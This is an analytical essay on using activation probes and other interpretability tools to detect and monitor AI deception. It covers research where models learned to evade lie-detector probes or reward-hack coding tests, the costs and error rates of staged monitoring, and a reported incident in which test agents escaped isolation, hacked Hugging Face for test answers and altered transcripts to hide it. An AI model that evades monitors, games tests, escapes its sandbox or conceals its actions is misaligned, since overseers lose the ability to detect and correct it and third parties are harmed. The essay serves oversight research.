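Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the prompt contains a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the prompt, so the experiment avoided most of the labelling problem.

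They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help score the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the probe caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2, because the simulated reviewers preferred lies they didn't notice. If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is below the reward for honesty whenever t is more than a third. But the calculation assumes that the model can't affect which lies the probe misses. If the model finds a kind of lie that the probe always misses, it earns 2 each time it tells one.

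The results depended on how much the model could experiment. When it wrote its own answers during training and learned from their scores, it sometimes learned to evade the probe and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. When it learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave could also get honest models from the first method if the probe caught enough lies, or if they penalised the model strongly enough for drifting from its starting point. They maximised:

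J = R − β × KL

R is the reward, KL measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. A large β makes training less likely to find unusual answers that fool the probe. It also limits everything else the model can learn, so a developer trying to add new abilities may not want to set it that high.

The probe always read the original model's activations as that model processed the text. The trained model could therefore evade the probe only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations.

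In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, coding tasks in which models learn to cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. Some models stayed honest. Others kept cheating but no longer triggered the probe, either because their activations changed or because the text they wrote did. Combining strong enough penalties for triggering the probe and for drift could produce honest models here too.

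Taufeeque and colleagues' most important finding for monitoring is that the model's activations sometimes changed enough to defeat the probe even when training didn't penalise the model for triggering it. The penalty itself encouraged changes only in what the model wrote. They show mathematically that the penalty should have only this effect, because this type of reinforcement learning uses the score to make some answers more likely, without passing any information back through the probe about how to alter the activations behind them.

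Ordinary training may make a probe obsolete even if the developer doesn't use it in training. The developer therefore has to test it again on the finished model, which requires more cases with reliable labels.

### The dispute over using internals in training

Critics of using interpretability in training want to keep it as an independent test because they expect that training on it will eventually make it unreliable. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion, raises this worry about the start-up Goodfire. If a developer uses its best lie detector to train a model to be honest, it needs another way to check whether the training worked. The AI Security Institute report that Taylor co-wrote recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. It also recommends that these sources be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources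 used in training. A second probe on the same layer would probably not meet this condition.

Supporters reply that all training rewards a stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already reward outputs that look honest, and nobody proposes to stop, even though this can teach a model only to look honest. Some aims, such as getting a model to behave well for reasons other than being watched, may also be easier to specify through internals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from FAR.AI, makes a similar case and reports early signs that such methods hold up under adversarial pressure.

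Goodfire tries to avoid the problem by not working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. A probe that penalises cheating has to withstand constant pressure from training if cheating is the easiest way to earn the main reward. But if an acceptable alternative is just as easy, a small penalty is enough to make training favour the alternative.

The best evidence for this view comes from Goodfire's own researchers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw invented facts. One pair of probes found doubtful claims, and another scored the model's attempts to fix them. The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, and a separate check penalised text that was unclear or off topic.

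The complete system reduced invented facts by 58%, as measured using another model that could search the web. Training accounted for only 10 percentage points of this, and the rest came from finding and correcting doubtful claims while the model wrote. The model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. After 360 steps of training, the scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

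This shows that training on internals doesn't always destroy the signal. But inventing facts was probably an easy case, because the model had little to gain from continuing. A model that gets more reward by cheating is closer to what Cundy and Gleave studied, where training could lead to either honesty or evasion. Prasad and colleagues also accept that evasion might appear with more training.

The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Research on small models is the only way to learn when evasion happens, and it does little harm to the ability to audit frontier models. For a model in use, a developer would need a good reason to train against its only reliable detector, since doing so could make the detector unreliable. Repeatedly retraining the probe as the model learns might make the training more effective, but it is probably riskier than using a frozen probe because it could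 push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read.

### Models that reason or remember in vectors

Every tool described so far was developed mainly on models that write a token after each pass. A model that feeds vectors back into itself still has activations, so researchers could train new probes on it. Labelling the examples would be harder, because a long run of hidden steps would produce no text to show when a plan first appeared. Researchers could label only the final action.

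The tools that produce words would have other problems. The Jacobian lens relies on the link between an activation and the words the model later writes. With a thousand hidden steps before the next word, that link would be much longer and probably noisier. NLAs begin their training with summaries of what a model might be thinking at a given point in a text, and a hidden step adds no new text to summarise. Researchers might solve both problems, but they couldn't assume that a tool's record on ordinary models still applied. Szablewski and colleagues found that results didn't always carry over even between two ordinary models of similar size.

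Smith and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about whether a model does something similar inside each time it deceives someone. A detector can work on new cases only if the model does. They compare this with a chess program that finds its moves by searching through possible continuations. The program may often move one piece to unmask an attack by another, and an opponent could learn to expect this, but each move can come separately out of the search without anything in the program representing the tactic. They suggest that hidden reasoning might resemble such a search in some ways, though they are reluctant to predict this without evidence from models with hidden reasoning.

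Hidden reasoning might also use methods that people wouldn't think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Although the task was simple and had a known answer, researchers understood the method only afterwards. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether this makes it harder to build tools for reading its internals afterwards. Measuring this in today's models would give developers some warning before they adopt a new design.

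UK AISI thinks memory is one of the sources of evidence that could degrade. An investigator can usually read what an agent saves now, but memory stored as vectors would be harder to read. A stored vector could also influence an action weeks later, when the text that produced it is no longer in the monitor's input. To interpret the vector, an investigator would probably need the version of the model that wrote it, and a model that keeps updating its weights may have overwritten that version by then.

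## Running internal monitors on deployed models

A tool that works well in an audit can still fail as a monitor, mainly because misconduct is rare and the transcripts are so numerous. Suppose a developer's models produce a million transcripts a day, and ten of them contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs more than 200 full-time reviewers.

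If a share π of transcripts is bad, and the monitor has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is:

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

In the example, only about 0.09% of alarms are real. Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because even a perfect catch rate would add only one true alarm a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000. It is also hard to show that a monitor is that accurate. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, the developer would need about 300,000 innocent transcripts that resemble real traffic to be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate was below 1 in 100,000.

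### Passing suspicious cases to a reviewer

The usual solution is to monitor in stages. A probe scores everything, and a language model reads only the transcripts that the probe flags. People then review the transcripts that the language model also flags.

Suppose the reviewing model also catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. The table compares four ways of using the two on the same million transcripts. In the last row, the developer has lowered the probe's threshold so that the probe catches 99% of bad transcripts but wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones.

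| Design | Bad transcripts caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Transcripts the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9 | About 10,000 | None |
| Reviewer alone | 9 | About 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Strict probe, then reviewer | 8.1 | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Loose probe, then reviewer | 8.9 | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

The strict probe reduces false alarms by 99% but nearly doubles missed cases, from 1 a day to 1.9. The loose probe catches most of those cases but requires ten times as much reading and produces ten times as many false alarms.

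Real systems will probably do worse than this, because the two monitors are likely to wrongly flag the same innocent transcripts. Legitimate security research, for example, tends to trigger almost any monitor. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent transcripts that the strict probe sent it, people would have to check about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100.

A more serious problem arises if the reviewer reads only text. Suppose three of the nine bad transcripts the probe flags contain no written sign of misconduct. The reviewer will dismiss those three and catch 90% of the other six, or 5.4. This system can never catch a case the reviewer alone would miss, so the probe saves money but provides no backup. Acting only when both monitors agree has the same flaw.

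The developer could avoid this by sending the probe's strongest alarms straight to people, or by giving the reviewer evidence from inside the model along with the text. Checking a random sample of dismissed cases is simpler but slow. In the example, the reviewer dismisses about 9,900 flagged transcripts a day, of which 3.6 are bad. People who checked 100 of these transcripts each day would find a bad one about once every four weeks.

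### What the monitoring costs

The main advantage of probes is their low cost. A monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the model, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, while a probe adds almost nothing. For each token, a model that uses 30 billion parameters does roughly 60 billion arithmetic operations, and a linear probe on 7,000 numbers adds about 14,000. Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently developed similar designs that combine probes with larger classifiers, which lowered both the cost and the error rate.

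If a reviewer costs as much per transcript as the model itself, reviewing every transcript adds 100% to the bill. Reviewing only the 1% that a strict probe flags adds about 1%, and reviewing the 10% that a loose probe flags adds about 10%. A judge that reads one transcript in a hundred is much less open to the objection from Goodfire, a vendor of interpretability tools, that language-model judges are slow and prohibitively expensive at scale.

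Running a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on every transcript would take a lot of compute. If a developer used it to describe 50 tokens in each transcript, as Anthropic's researchers did when they measured evaluation awareness, and each description took 500 tokens, the NLA would write 25,000 tokens per transcript. That is two and a half times the length of a 10,000-token transcript. If the developer ran it only on the 1% of transcripts that a probe had flagged, the average across all transcripts would fall to 250 tokens, which is practical. The descriptions would also give the reviewer some evidence that isn't in the text.

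*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to probes that requires no interpretability and that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little computation because the key-value cache already holds the conversation and the assessment is only a few tokens long.

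On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But the 78% measures agreement with another text-based monitor, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed. The method was designed to catch misuse by users. As a check on the model's own conduct, it would have the same weakness as training models to confess, because it relies on the model's own account of its behavior.

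### Where the probe runs and what to store

Activations exist only briefly, in the memory of the processors that run the model. A live probe therefore has to be part of the software that serves the model and produce its score before the activations disappear. Alternatively, the developer can save the text and run it through the model again later. This replay recovers essentially the same activations, and it is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. But it happens too late to stop anything the model did, and it works only if the developer still has that version of the model.

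Saving the activations themselves takes a lot of space. Goodfire, a vendor, reports in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* that one layer's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, took up about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens after compression. That is 11 kilobytes per token, compared with about 4 bytes for the text itself. Goodfire also reports that Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, one layer's activations for all of them would fill more than 10,000 terabytes.

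A developer is more likely to save only the scores. Storing a 4-byte score from each of a hundred probes would take 400 bytes per token, and far less if the developer kept only the highest score in each passage. But the developer couldn't apply a new probe to old activations, because they wouldn't have been saved. To check whether a new kind of misconduct discovered in December also happened in October, the developer would have to replay October's transcripts through October's model.

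Henry proposes a similar compromise, using probes to detect specific concepts, because he considers it infeasible to record everything a model computes but unacceptable to record nothing.

### Very long sessions

An agent may work for days, and its transcript can run to millions of tokens. Suppose a monitor gives a separate score to every 1,000 tokens and wrongly flags 0.1% of these passages. A session of a million tokens contains 1,000 passages, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

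1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep false alarms to 1% of sessions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 passage in 100,000. Google DeepMind's rolling-window probes handled very long prompts, but their error rates were for a single prompt. An agent's session also includes everything its tools return, and some of that text will be about hacking or deception even when the agent is behaving well.

The monitor could require several suspicious passages before it raises an alarm. This would remove many isolated errors, but it would also delay the alarm and could miss misconduct that takes only one step. The right number of passages depends on what the agent can do. An agent may be able to delete a database within a single passage, while preparing an intrusion usually takes much longer.

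### Starting again with every model

A probe's weights fit only one model, so a developer has to retrain the probe for each new model. The developer can often reuse the labelled texts if the labels depend only on what the text contains. If the labels depend on what the model intended, the developer needs new examples from the new model.

Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, take more work to replace. Goodfire says a useful sparse autoencoder for a small model needs activations from tens of millions of tokens, while one for a model of Kimi K2 Thinking's size needs billions. At 100 tokens per second, one processor would need about a year to collect 3 billion, so the work has to run on many processors at once.

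The developer has to retrain the tools and then check whether they still work, which is harder. Taufeeque and colleagues found that ordinary training can change a model's activations enough to defeat a probe, even one that was not used in training. A developer that releases a model every two months therefore needs a test set of confirmed misconduct that it can run before each release, with enough time left to act on the result.

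### After an alarm

A developer could respond to an alarm by stopping the agent automatically, alerting a person or only logging it. Stopping the agent is the safest of these, but also the most disruptive when the alarm is false. In the example, a false-positive rate of 1% would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. A developer might accept that for agents that can change the developer's own security systems, but probably not for agents that help customers fix their websites.

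Goodfire suggests pausing a training run when a probe detects reward hacking, then looking for the broken or impossible tasks that encouraged it. This is sensible, but the hacking that remains after the developer repairs those tasks may be the kind the probe doesn't detect. Korbak and colleagues warned of a similar problem with text monitors. To check for hacking that the probe misses, the developer needs a second detector that isn't used to choose which tasks to repair.

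### What the companies run

Until recently, companies used their deployed probes, such as those in Gemini, mostly to monitor users. By the end of 2026, two companies were also using internal evidence to watch for misconduct by the models themselves.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the company's system for monitoring the agents it uses internally. The lowest layer consists of activation probes. Above them, in order, are a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of its internal traffic and has people try to evade the monitors.

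OpenAI uses these probes on its own agents, but it is unclear whether they serve as a backup when text monitoring fails. If a reviewer that mainly reads text can dismiss whatever the probes flag, they make text monitoring more efficient without covering for its failures. To settle this, OpenAI would have to show what happens when the probes raise an alarm and the text looks innocent.

Anthropic has gone further, with methods that translate activations into text. Lindsey reported in December that these methods are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. Seven months earlier, Taylor and colleagues had found that developers used such advanced methods only experimentally, in audits. Lindsey's team also says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which still leaves room for them as a secondary one. This judgement is believable because it comes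 from the people with the most reason to promote the tools, and it fits the evidence that NLA descriptions can include invented details.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well either system works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines monitoring that companies carry out after their agents have acted, and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about it. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts of simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. In the staged example, the probe flags 90% of the bad transcripts, but people see at most 81%, and only 54% if a third of the flagged cases leave no sign in the text.

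OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. The GovAI paper points out that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues' 78% has the same weakness, because neither figure can include cases that nobody else found.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best public case for asking what monitoring would have changed. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capability. The agents were supposed to work in separate, isolated environments. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 of them instead collaborated on a message board, and about 700 took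 part in the attack to get the answers to their test.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were communicating through Artifactory, an internal server for software packages. In early July, the agents compromised that server and caused an outage. They later used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in it to reach the internet.

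OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, and that its production safeguards would have classified the activity as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, the first because the agents wrote a great deal about what they were doing. But a replay of one known incident is an easy test. OpenAI may have improved the monitor since July with this incident in mind, and a replay can't show how many false alarms the same settings would have raised on ordinary work.

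If OpenAI is right, the main failure was a lack of coverage, since no such monitor was running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses safeguard coverage in internal evaluations separately.

Other developers had the same gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the Claude models in the company's own incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini broke out of another company's test environment and hacked several firms. Developers are most likely to turn safeguards off when they test dangerous abilities, so monitoring is most needed during those tests. A monitor that only watches the model, without blocking it, can stay on without affecting the result.

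It is less clear what an internal monitor would have added. A probe for hacking would have fired constantly, because hacking was the assignment. Such probes also flagged much of the authorised work when Anthropic ran them on its own incidents. A probe for concealment might have been more useful, since many of the agents wanted to hide what they had done from a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They altered some of those transcripts, but they would have had more trouble altering probe scores that the serving software had saved elsewhere. However, a protected copy of the transcripts would have given the investigators much of the same benefit at lower cost.

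The stronger argument for internal access is that it could have helped the investigation. METR and Redwood Research had to work from transcripts and messages, and the research model that did most of the damage was unavailable even to OpenAI's researchers. A developer can easily avoid this problem by keeping a copy of any model involved in a serious incident and letting investigators use it. By Henry's count, neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

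Even so, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire that summer, while staff were trying to understand the breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

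METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is one reviewer's judgement, and METR did not set out to compare internal monitors with text monitors. It still matters because a conclusion that rests on models' limited abilities will stop holding as models improve, so the argument will later have to rely more on monitoring. Someone who read only the public report would also have come away with too favourable a view of that monitoring.

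In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary that covers METR's questions about the report's methods, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. The criticism is possible partly because Anthropic has been open, since a company can't receive a review like this one if it lets nobody see its withheld examples.

### What outsiders can see

*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run and finds some commercial technology for fifteen of them, but no provider offers activation monitoring through its interface. Businesses that run agents on a closed model can therefore check only the agents' actions and any reasoning text the provider shares. With an open-weight model, they can train and run their own probes if they have the hardware.

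Providers have reasons to withhold a model's activations, which could reveal parts of the prompt that the provider wants to keep secret and might help a competitor copy the model. A provider could return only a probe's score, but then anyone trying to evade the probe could adjust their prompts until the score fell. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over training. Providers might reasonably share scores only with selected customers.

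For closed models, Henry proposes running a smaller open-weight model on the same text and probing the smaller model instead. This classifier would be cheap for customers, but it would be closer to monitoring text than to reading the closed model's internals. The same is true of the probe applied to another model as it processed Gemini agents' transcripts.

Most disclosure proposals concentrate on written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* includes indicators of how natural, faithful and useful the text is, and proposes that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and details of the model's architecture. Outsiders need the raw text to reproduce the other figures. According to the paper, publicity should discourage developers from letting monitorability decline, but it acknowledges that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting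 a substantial decline. None of the paper's indicators measures how well a developer can monitor activations.

The GovAI recommendations would apply to either kind of monitor. Under them, companies would report what fraction of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment, and what fraction of simulated attacks reaches human review. Reporting the fraction of output monitored would have exposed the gap at OpenAI before July if the company had counted its internal tests as a type of deployment.

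Some figures are too sensitive to publish because describing what a monitor misses also shows how to evade it. One solution is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out six claims for these evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which might share the flaws of the models they monitor. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

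Anthropic has made a similar commitment. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company oversees its agents and announces a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. With that access, evaluators could take simulated attacks that the text monitor missed and count how many the internal monitor caught, how many a person eventually saw, and how many false alarms the company had to accept. The published figures don't allow this comparison.
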